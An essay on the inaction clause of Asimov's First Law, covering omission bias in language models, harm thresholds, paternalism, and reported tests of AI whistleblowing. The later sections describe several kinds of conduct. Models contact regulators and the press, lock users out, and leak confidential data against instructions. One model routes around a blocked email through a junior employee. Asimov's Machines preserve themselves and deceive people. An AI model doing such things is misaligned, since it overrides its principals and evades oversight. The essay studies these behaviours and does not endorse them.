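| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

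A model answering at random would choose inaction in both versions a quarter of the time, and action in both just as often. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a better measure of bias than the first column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly biased towards inaction, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o are slightly biased towards action. In the three families of open models where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model was less biased.

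These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from five schools disagreed. On a random sample of all their usable dilemmas, the average for their eight main models was 17 per cent rather than 30. The test also required a bare "yes" or "no". When the models reasoned first, the average on the original 218 dilemmas fell to 14 per cent, although the share of answers favouring action in both versions rose from 6 to 14 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026, which weren't tested, usually reason before they answer, so they may well do better.

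The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because inaction is always the "no" answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements.

### What the experiments show about right and wrong

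Surveys of blame can tell a manufacturer how customers or a jury may react when a robot stands by. They can't show that the robot should have acted, since most people could be wrong, but they may help explain why people distinguish causing harm from allowing it. If the reason is what victims are entitled to, we would expect people to hold robots and humans to the same rule. Respondents didn't do so in the mine scenario, which suggests that the distinction's appeal depends partly on the agent, for example on sympathy for a person who can't bring himself to kill.

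Philosophers who rely on intuitions have reason to worry about wording. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72 per cent of people preferred a treatment that would certainly save 200 out of 600 patients. When the description said that 400 would die, only 22 per cent chose the same treatment. Kamm replies that the distinction between causing and allowing harm still holds in cases where wording can't explain it. For example, a driver taking five people to hospital for an antidote may not run over someone blocking the road, although all six stand to lose their lives. Relying on the distinction also risks circularity, because experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in 2008 suggested that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing.

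The name "omission bias" partly assumes that language models are wrong to treat causing harm and allowing it differently. Someone who accepts Quinn's view might consistently answer "no" both to ordering the deer's death and to stopping the friend, because interfering needs a stronger justification than standing back. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that correcting a bias means choosing which biases a model should have, and suggests judging each one partly by how well it works in practice.

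The tendency to answer "no" is much harder to defend. Suppose a doctor asks a model "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I stay silent?", and it answers "no" both times. Together, the answers imply that she should both stay silent and report her colleague, so at least one is wrong on any theory of doing and allowing harm.

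## How much foresight the duty demands

The robots at Hyper Base dragged technicians out of the gamma fields before anyone was in danger, because a man might lose track of time and stay too long. Every duty to prevent harm relies on predictions like this one, so somebody has to decide how unlikely or remote a harm must be before a robot may ignore it.

### A threshold for acting

A simple rule compares the harm a robot can expect to prevent with the cost of preventing it. If *p* is the chance of harm when the robot does nothing, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of intervening, the robot should intervene when

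*p* × *H* > *C*

The threshold probability is therefore *C*/*H*. Suppose a lethal dose of radiation counts as 1,000 units of harm, a spoiled experiment counts as 1 unit, and one technician in 100,000 forgets to come out (all invented figures). The threshold is then one in 1,000. The actual risk is a hundred times smaller, so the robot should leave the technician alone.

The First Law changes the answer because it counts only harm to humans, not a spoilt experiment or a ruined robot. If pulling the technician out doesn't hurt him, *C* and the threshold are both zero, so the robot must act on any possibility of harm, however remote. The robots were therefore applying the Law correctly when they said they couldn't take chances.

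They did overlook that a robot destroyed in the field can't save anyone later, which matters under the First Law. The robots at the electric cables pointed this out. If a robot had a one-in-100 chance of saving a life later, it would give up a thousand times as much protection as it gained by running in. It should therefore have stayed out of any field strong enough to destroy it. For weaker fields, the threshold would still be zero.

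An intervention can also hurt someone. Clarke notes that Asimov's stories are inconsistent about how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely but serious one. The formula gives an answer. Suppose a robot can save a man from a loose roof tile by knocking him out of the way, but doing so will bruise him. Count the bruise as 1 unit of harm and his death as 1,000. If the tile has a one-in-100 chance of killing him, the expected harm is 10 units, so the robot should knock him aside. If the chance is one in 2,000, the expected harm is half a unit, so it should just shout. But as Clarke points out, probabilities like these are usually judgements, and a robot that misjudges the tile will make the wrong choice.

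### False alarms among a billion users

A low threshold causes the most trouble when the danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million is planning violence. A detector catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the detector is probably more accurate than any real one.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
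|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 |

Only about one flag in 1,011 is correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any particular user, but there are so many harmless users that false flags far outnumber correct ones. Catching the remaining ten planners would hardly change this. Cutting the false flags to a tenth of their number would make one flag in 102 correct.

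Whether the company should send the police to every flagged user depends on the threshold, which can change with a guess about how often visits prevent attacks. If a mistaken visit does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 10,000, and visits always prevent attacks, the threshold is one in 10,000. Flagged users are well above it, so the company should send the police, even though this would mean about a million mistaken visits. But if a visit prevents only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to one in 1,000. Flagged users then fall just below it, and the company should not send the police to all of them.

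Human reviewers can improve the odds. If they clear 99 per cent of the innocent users and 10 per cent of the planners, they will refer 891 planners and about 10,000 innocent users, so roughly one referral in 12 will be right. At five minutes a flag, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours.

With a threshold of zero, the detector would be pointless, because the company would have to investigate all one billion users. Even an unflagged user has about a one-in-100-million chance of planning an attack.

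### When to stop looking and act

More information reduces false alarms, but a robot that keeps gathering it may act too late. Clarke calls this "paralysis by analysis". Engineers have seen similar behavior in a real robot.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that simulated the near future twice a second, predicting what would happen to itself and a second robot after each of its possible moves. The second robot, standing in for a human, rolled towards a virtual hole that it couldn't detect. If some moves left the "human" safer than others, the first robot chose among the safest. In practice, this meant heading the second robot off so that it swerved.

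The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second. The researchers used this to test about 30 moves for 10 seconds each. Looking 30 seconds ahead would have left time for only ten moves.

When one "human" was in danger, the robot rescued it every time. The researchers then sent two towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot sometimes "dithers". It would start towards one, detect danger to the other and change course, and by then it was too late to reach either. He had deliberately not given it a rule for choosing, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one.

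Asimov had already suggested a rule in *The Robots of Dawn*. In a passage Clarke quotes, a robot facing two equally bad outcomes picks one unpredictably and then sticks to it. The second step is just as important as the first. Winfield's robot reconsidered twice a second, so a rule against changing course without a clear reason would probably have saved somebody in many of the 14 failed runs.

A robot that picks at random still needs a rule for when to stop gathering information. The usual answer is that it should keep looking as long as the likely improvement in its decision outweighs the harm of delay. Suppose a robot finds a man slumped at a bus stop, and there is a one-in-20 chance that his heart has stopped. If it has, his chance of survival falls by about 10 percentage points a minute. Spending ten seconds checking his breathing adds less than a one-in-1,000 risk of death and will probably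 spare a sleeping man chest compressions. If he isn't breathing, consulting a cardiologist for three minutes before starting compressions would lower his chance of survival by about 30 percentage points, for very little benefit.

Deciding whether to keep looking ahead also takes time, and so does deciding whether to consider that question. Designers can end this regress only by setting a time limit in advance, as Winfield's team did when it chose half a second.

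### From preventing harm to monitoring people

A robot can't weigh a danger it hasn't detected, and Clarke argues that the Laws would be ineffective in a robot with inadequate senses. Looking for danger may prevent harm, so a robot with a duty to prevent it also has to decide how often to look.

Suppose a care robot checks on an old man who lives alone. He falls on average *f* times an hour, each hour on the floor does him *h* units of harm, and each check costs *c*. If the robot checks every *T* hours, he will lie on the floor for an average of *T*/2 hours after a fall. The total cost per hour is

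*c*/*T* + *f* × *h* × *T*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (*f* × *h*))

If he falls once in 1,000 hours, an hour on the floor does 100 units of harm and each check disturbs him by 0.2 units (invented figures again), the robot should look in every two hours. If a camera cuts the disturbance to a hundredth of that, it should look every 12 minutes. If checks don't disturb him at all, *T* is zero and the robot should watch constantly.

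The First Law tends towards that last case. It gives no weight to the robot's time or the cost of electricity. Waking the man at three in the morning might count as harming him, but watching him with a silent camera wouldn't, unless losing his privacy is a harm. A robot that could watch him but doesn't is then, through inaction, allowing any fall it misses.

An AI company with an unlimited duty to prevent violence would be in the same position, since it could have found any threat in an unread conversation by reading it. The *Osman* test also requires the police to look for risks, because it covers those they ought to know about, but they need only do what is reasonable.

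### Lenman's cluelessness problem

The inaction clause also doesn't specify how soon the harm must come. In Asimov's later novels, a robot objects that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", while the Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole, deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to individuals involves probabilities too, but agrees that the probabilities are much harder to estimate for groups. They are harder still to estimate for people who don't yet exist.

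The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people know almost nothing about the total effects of what they do. Someone who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago might have been saving an ancestor of Hitler. Trivial acts can have effects as large, because they change which people are born, as in the paralysis argument. Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his reasoning roughly as follows:

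1. Many important acts, and many trivial ones, affect which people will exist. These acts have vast effects that nobody can predict.
2. The effects people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If so, people can hardly ever tell which acts are right.
4. The Holocaust also changed who was born later. A consequentialist therefore can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it.
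5. But he plainly did act wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

The same problem affects a rule that forbids a robot from allowing harm at any time in the future. A robot that pulls a drowning girl out of a pond may be allowing a massacre by one of her descendants, but if it leaves her there, it may be allowing a massacre that a descendant would have prevented.

### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

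One reply is that an act's effects fade with time. Greaves rejects this in *Cluelessness* (2016), arguing that even helping an old lady across the road changes which people are born, and that the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation.

The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out, as Greaves shows using the mathematics of random walks. Suppose someone wins £1 for each head and loses £1 for each tail. After 100 tosses, she will be, on average, about £8 ahead or behind. After a million tosses, she will be about £800 ahead or behind. Likewise, the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly add up to something much larger than the benefit to her.

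But before the first toss, the gambler's expected winnings are zero. Greaves argues that the same is true of unforeseeable effects. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past, by a parallel chain of events. Since we have no reason to think either more likely, these possibilities don't affect which act has the better expected result, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit.

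This reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no more evidence for one than for another. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Under it, the probability that an unknown book has a red cover seems to be one half if the alternatives are red and not red, but much lower if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be true, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

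Other replies don't need perfect symmetry. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. Dorsey, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, which most people don't treat as a reason to doubt that ordinary objects exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes point out that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so the girl in the pond matters just as much when the long-term future is unpredictable.

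These replies help a robot that compares its options by the total harm it expects, but not one that must act on any possibility of harm, because symmetrical possibilities cancel only if the robot weighs them against each other. A robot that had to act on every possibility would have a reason to save the girl and a reason not to, each based on a hypothetical dictator.

### When the evidence points both ways

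Greaves thinks a different kind of case is harder. Giving people insecticide-treated bednets saves children from malaria. It may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. She calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than she believes.

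Reporting dangerous chatbot users to the police could be a complex case. Reports may stop attacks, but they may also lead dangerous people to keep quiet, as the duty to warn may have done with therapists' patients. Suppose reasonable estimates of a reporting programme's net effect range from two lives lost to three lives saved. Greaves considers several rules for choosing under a range of estimates. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so a chatbot company may start the programme or not. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so starting the programme and not starting it are both forbidden.

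The restrictive rule leaves a machine, like the robot with two drowning swimmers, with no permissible action. Greaves isn't satisfied with the liberal rule either, because it doesn't explain why such choices make people so uncomfortable. But designers only need a rule that always leaves the machine at least one permissible action, and the liberal rule does. Greaves also observes that everyday decisions, such as which job to accept, have the same structure, and most people manage to make them.

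### Three ways to limit foresight

A designer could limit a robot's duty to prevent harm by having it ignore harms that are too unlikely, too far in the future or not actually known to it. The table applies one version of each limit to three cases, again with invented probabilities.

| Case | Acts only if the chance is above one in 1,000 | Acts only on harm within a day | Acts only if it knows harm will follow |
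|---|---|---|---|
| A technician might overstay in a gamma field (one in 100,000) | Leaves him | Drags him out | Leaves him |
| A builder breathes asbestos dust and may get cancer in 30 years (one in 20) | Warns him | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| A glass of milk might be poisoned (one in a billion) | Serves it | Tests it first | Serves it |

A fixed probability threshold deals well with all three, but it lets small risks add up. A robot that ignores a one-in-2,000 danger every morning will have ignored a one-in-six danger by the end of the year. A fixed threshold also ignores unlikely catastrophes, such as a dam failure above a large town that has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening this year. The formula *C*/*H* avoids this by lowering the threshold as the harm grows. But it makes the robot easy to manipulate, because someone who says a million lives are at stake needs only a one-in-a-million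 chance of being right to outweigh a real danger to one person.

A time limit excludes distant harms, such as those a future dictator might cause, but the robot then ignores slow harms even when they are likely and easy to prevent. The limit must also be longer than the slowest rescue. Winfield's robot could travel at most a metre in the 10 seconds it looked ahead, so it might have detected a danger two metres away too late. Human violence can take much longer to develop, as it did at Tumbler Ridge.

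If the duty to prevent harm requires actual knowledge, robots don't have to watch endlessly for danger. A character in *The Naked Sun* adds "knowingly" to the First Law, having noticed that a murderer can exploit what robots don't know. As Clarke describes it, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and neither knows that it is helping to poison anyone. The added word makes the Law more accurate but doesn't prevent the poisoning.

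The clause also doesn't make clear what the robot has to know. If the robot must know that harm will follow, it can ignore the builder, who may never get cancer. If it only has to know that harm is possible, the robots at Hyper Base already knew enough for the duty to apply, and the designer still needs a probability threshold.

A workable duty probably has to combine these limits. The robot could act on dangers it knows about when the expected harm outweighs all the drawbacks of intervening, including disruption to the work and loss of privacy. People would decide in advance what it must look for and how often. A smoke alarm, for example, tests the air day and night but doesn't monitor conversations, and nobody expects it to detect burglars.

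## Whether preventing harm leads to control over people

A smoke alarm protects people but can't control what they do. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov imagined protective machines with far more power. Four giant computers called the Machines, one for each of the world's four Regions, plan the world's economy. They obey the First Law, and under their management war, famine and unemployment have disappeared.

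Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain falls behind. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, discovers that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines. But Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are causing the trouble on purpose.

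### The argument of "The Evitable Conflict"

Calvin's explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. The Machines work for all of humanity, so the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, to allow it to come to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else does.
3. The likeliest cause of such disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves before they do anything else.
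5. The Society's members threaten them, so the Machines must ease those people out of important jobs, hurting them as little as possible.
6. Executives can't escape by ignoring a Machine's advice, because the Machine allows for their disobedience in its next answer.
7. People would be unhappy if they knew all this, so the Machines must not tell them.

Self-preservation is supposed to be a robot's last duty. Clarke notes that the Second Law seems to require a robot to let people dismantle it on command, although some stories make an exception when obeying would harm a human. That exception fully covers the Machines, because the whole economy depends on them.

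A Machine can correct for disobedience that it can predict. Suppose the world needs 110,000 tons of steel, and a director always produces 10 per cent more than his Machine recommends. The Machine recommends 100,000 tons, so the director produces the 110,000 it planned while thinking he has defied it. This works less well if the director is unpredictable. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to add the 10 per cent, the Machine can only get his average output right.

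When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the steel surplus, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin points out that this is different from saying there is no explanation. Clarke instead reads the deliberate errors as a way to persuade people that robots are fallible and that humans still have a role. On either reading, the Machines mislead the people they serve.

Calvin admits that she is guessing, and one of Byerley's officials gives him a reason to doubt her. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls the Machine a labour-saving device and says his people could manage without it, though less well and less quickly. If he is right, losing the Machines would be a setback rather than a catastrophe, and they would have much less reason to protect themselves. Calvin's theory is also hard to test. She predicts that Byerley will fail if he tries to ban the Society,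 but governments often fail for other reasons, so his failure would not show that the Machines were responsible.

Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces that they didn't understand but the Machines do. She adds that people don't know what is ultimately good for them. If that is a simpler farming society, the Machines will lead them there, preferably without telling them. She thinks this may be wonderful, because it puts an end to war.

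Her comparison with the weather overlooks that the Machines adjust to everything people do to resist them. People who suffered a drought could store grain for the next one, and the weather didn't change in response. If the Machines are wrong about what is good for humanity, people have no way to find out or to dismiss them.

Byerley isn't an ideal defender of freedom, though. A few minutes earlier he was planning to outlaw the Society and make every senior manager swear not to belong to it.

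### Information, power and staying switched on

To prevent a harm, a machine has to notice it, be able to stop it, and still be running and free to act at the time. Suppose each of these has an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others. The machine then prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the harms it faces. If nobody can switch it off or overrule it, the third chance rises to 100 per cent, and it prevents 64 per cent. Better sensors would raise the first chance and more powerful equipment the second, so a machine that counts only harm has a reason to pursue both, as well as freedom from human control.

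The same thing happens on a small scale in "Reason", an earlier story in *I, Robot*. A robot on a space station shuts its human colleagues out of the control room. They conclude it is following the First Law, because it can hold a dangerous energy beam steadier than they can.

But these advantages help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different aims would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for a simplified class of decision problems, in which the best strategy for most goals keeps the machine's options open, which usually means avoiding being switched off.

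The table compares the Machines with a machine that is only forbidden to cause harm, and with one that has no laws and whose only goal is to make as much steel as possible.

| Behaviour | Must prevent harm | Must only not cause harm | Must only make steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects itself | Yes, since people would suffer without it | No, since it harms nobody while switched off | Yes, since it makes no steel while switched off |
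| Removes opponents | Yes, as gently as possible | No | Yes, as roughly as it needs to |
| Allows for disobedience | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hides what it is doing | Yes | Perhaps, if the truth would hurt | Yes, if people would otherwise stop it |

A machine that is only forbidden to cause harm may still get a goal from its orders, but people can cancel those orders. An order to shut down would stop a robot under the Modified First Law, but a robot under the full First Law must refuse that order whenever somebody needs its help to avoid harm.

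Calvin's reason for the secrecy depends only on the ban on injuring people. In "Liar!", which Asimov published before the inaction clause, a robot already deceives people to spare their feelings.

So most of the pattern would follow from any sufficiently ambitious goal. The inaction clause adds a reason to interfere with people who aren't in the machine's way. A steel-making machine would ignore a rock climber who had no effect on steel production, but a machine with an unlimited duty to prevent harm would have to stop him from climbing.

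Preventing harm can also be a reason to let people interrupt a machine. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is unsure what people want can do better by letting a person switch it off. Suppose a machine has a plan that will prevent 10 units of harm if it has understood the situation, and cause 200 units if it hasn't. A human supervisor would block every bad plan, but also 30 per cent of good ones.

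| Chance that the plan is good | Expected benefit of acting alone | Expected benefit of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −11 | 6.3 |
| 99% | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The machine should ask first when it is 90 per cent sure and go ahead alone when it is 99 per cent sure. This safeguard depends on the machine's doubt, so it is weakest when the machine is confident, even if that confidence is misplaced. Designers who want people to stay in charge therefore need a separate rule that the machine must accept interruption.

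### The Zeroth Law

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned the Machines' duty to humanity into the Zeroth Law, which outranks the other laws. Clarke explains that the First Law, read strictly, would require a robot to protect one person even if this doomed everyone else. The Zeroth Law fixes this fault by allowing the robot to sacrifice that person.

The robots, not their engineers, write the new law. They notice that designers can already change the First Law's effect by changing a robot's definition of a human being. They then wonder whether robots might modify the laws too. This thought is so close to forbidden that one of them can't finish saying it.

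The Machines in the 1950 story harm individuals only slightly, by making them lose a job or a factory. The robots in the 1985 novel go much further. Giskard, who can read and alter human minds, lets a device slowly make the Earth's crust radioactive because he judges that humanity will do better if people have to leave and settle the galaxy. He isn't sure he is right, and the conflict with the First Law destroys his brain.

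Concealment also becomes more extreme. According to Clarke, a telepathic robot in the later novels manipulates people into solving problems. Because knowing that such a robot exists would distress them, the laws permit it to make anyone who finds out forget. The robots also conclude that choosing between groups of people isn't enough, and that "we must be able to shape".

A human roboticist in *Robots and Empire* objects that humanity is an abstraction, so nobody can see an injury to it the way they can see an injury to a person. A robot later answers that it can detect the hum of the whole population's mental activity. This is a weak answer, because detecting that people are thinking doesn't reveal what would be good for them in a thousand years.

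Because humanity is an abstraction, control is easier to justify in its name than in the name of a particular person. If a robot drags a man away from a cliff, he can object that he is the person it claims to be helping and doesn't want help, but nobody can make that objection on behalf of humanity. Clarke adds that the robots decide what "humanity" means, and could come to include themselves in it and eventually exclude everyone else.

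He also notices that people in the later novels become "placid, comfortable, and unmoving". If stagnation is a harm to humanity, the robots have broken the Zeroth Law by keeping people so safe.

### Risks that people choose

A protective machine could end up running people's lives even without grand theories about humanity, because people constantly take risks with their own safety. Interfering with people against their will for their own good is paternalism. Clarke quotes a character who mocks robots for this, saying that a robot mustn't hurt anyone unless it can prove the hurt is "for the human being's ultimate good after all".

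The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He added, "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

Mill thought it could be acceptable to stop someone who doesn't know he is in danger. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back. This doesn't violate his liberty, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. But if the bridge is merely risky and he understands the risk, others may only warn him.

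This gives a sensible answer to the problem at Hyper Base. A technician who walks into the gamma field for a few minutes has chosen that exposure, so the robots should leave him alone. If he loses track of time, he hasn't chosen to stay for an hour, so a robot may remind him of the time and, if he is too dazed to answer, pull him out.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's view in a 1971 essay and later in *Harm to Self* (1986). He distinguished soft paternalism, which stops people only when their choice isn't voluntary enough, from hard paternalism, which also overrides voluntary choices. He accepted only soft paternalism. In one of his examples, a patient asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor believes will harm him. The patient may say that the drug is harmless, that he wants to be harmed, or that the pleasure is worth the harm.

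If the drug is dangerous, the first patient has made a factual mistake, and stopping him is like stopping the man from crossing Mill's unsafe bridge. The second patient's wish is odd enough to justify a delay while somebody checks whether he is ill. The third may simply have different priorities from his doctor. Feinberg holds that the larger and more permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A robot could therefore accept a casual "yes" from someone who wants a third helping of pudding, but not from someone who wants to swallow a bottle of sleeping pills.

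No choice is perfectly voluntary. People are tired, badly informed or under pressure, and a machine that knows much more than they do could find a mistake behind almost anything they decide. Calvin argues this way when she attributes people's resistance to the Machines to "ignorant prejudices". To prevent a machine from overruling people on these grounds, designers would have to make it judge a choice by what an ordinary adult understands, and let people act on beliefs it considers false once it has told them so.

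Part of Mill's case is also weaker against a machine than against a government. He thought that people usually know their own interests better than officials do, but a machine that has watched someone for years may predict what will make him happy better than he can. Mill's other argument, that people develop judgement and character by making choices, still applies, because a machine that chooses for them takes away that chance to develop even when it chooses well.

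The First Law needs a broad meaning of "harm" and a separate exception for consent. Feinberg noted that, in Mill's principle, harming someone means wronging them as well as damaging their interests, and a person who freely consents isn't wronged. That meaning would exclude risks people accept, but it would also allow a robot to let a swimmer drown in an accident, since nobody has wronged him.

### Whether control counts as harm

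A defender of the First Law may reply that losing control of one's life is itself a harm, so a robot that takes over has broken the Law. Whether this reply works depends on why losing control is bad.

If control over people is bad only because they find it distressing, a machine can avoid the harm by hiding what it does, and the duty to prevent distress would require it to. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" follow this reasoning when they refuse to explain the steel surplus.

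The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that people can suffer harm without knowing it. A man whose friends betray and mock him behind his back is badly off, even if they are always friendly to his face. Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On these views, hidden control is still a harm, and arguably a worse one than open control, because its victims can't object.

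Counting the loss of freedom as a harm makes the objection much stronger, but it still allows control whenever control prevents more harm than it does. Suppose a climber has a one-in-100 chance of dying on a cliff. If his death counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units. If stopping him does 5 units of harm to his freedom, the robot will stop him. To protect his freedom fully, the robot has to treat respect for his choices as a side constraint, which no amount of expected benefit can outweigh.

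Counting people's loss of control as harm also expands what robots must prevent. Employers, parents and governments control people too, and the inaction clause would require robots to stop them when they go too far. To protect people's freedom, robots could soon be supervising everyone with any authority.

A rule against deception would at least let people see what the machine was doing. Asimov gave his later robots a weak one. In a passage Clarke quotes from *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot prefers truth to untruth if the harm is about equal either way. That rule wouldn't have made the Machines reveal what they were doing, since Calvin thinks the truth would have done more harm than silence.

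### AI models that report wrongdoing unasked

AI models have overridden the people they were working for to protect others. The best-known examples come from tests of Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. Mill's principle doesn't rule out interfering with the wrongdoers in these tests, since they endanger other people, but people disagree about whether a machine should be the one to stop them.

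In the system card for Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes a simulation in which the model worked as an assistant at a drug company. After a simulated user asked a loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators and falsely report three deaths as unrelated to the drug. Before the user could step in, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. It warned of preventable heart attacks, strokes and deaths, so its stated purpose was to protect people.

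The prompt had encouraged this by telling the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when it conflicted with routine procedures. Given similar prompts and command-line access, Opus 4 also locked users out of computer systems. Subtler prompts produced milder versions of the same behaviour.

Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 by Opus 4, 45 by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 by Sonnet 3.5 and 36 by Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing, and many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic called such interventions "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that they could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

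Other companies' models did the same. The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test that gives a model incriminating company documents and the means to report them. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, gives the results for a version with an email tool and the same instruction to act boldly:

| Model | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 80% |
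| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just under 75% | About 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 45% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Just over 25% | 0% |

Willison regards the exercise as play-acting. The models had instructions to follow their conscience, clear evidence of crime and a tool for sending email, and they did as the prompt suggested. The criticism is fair, but companies do write grand instructions for their assistants, and some of those companies may break the law.

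When Willison tried a version of the test, the models' reports disagreed. Opus 4 reported at least 12 deaths to regulators, while o4-mini, which wrote only to the company's own compliance and legal staff, reported seven. Both described 50,000 to 100,000 patients as at risk of harm. DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* and ProPublica that an estimated 100,000 could die, exaggerating a fraud that was real within the test.

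In October 2025, Anthropic published an experiment using Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated situations. The researchers gave models routine office tasks and placed evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models were most likely to report it when their instructions gave them wide autonomy, and more likely when the organisation's leaders were involved. But some tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. The researchers suggest that the models may have been influenced by familiar story patterns more than by a consistent drive to reduce harm.

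Whistleblowing scores varied widely between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 in the original scenario and GPT-5 scored about 0.25. GPT-5 scored under 0.05 when it was not granted autonomy.

### Newer models and unauthorised action

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in longer simulations. In one simulation, the model works on the laptop of Marcus, a startup founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice for him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking action, but while he was away it warned the investors not to rely on the notice. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also contacted the victims in some runs.

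In a second simulation, an AI company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. The assistant had reported the problem internally, and the company's leaders had told it to drop the matter. Thirteen models were run 20 times each, and in nine of the 260 runs the assistant sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Three of the nine were runs of Opus 4.7.

That count leaves out indirect methods. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked it. It then turned to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher. It gave her evidence, kept her informed of the consequences of silence, and helped her word a question for a channel where it couldn't post. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act, and warned her about the risk to her job. Jenny had often started the conversations herself, so this fell short of coercion. But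 she would have borne the consequences of acting, and the assistant had got around the limits on its own access.

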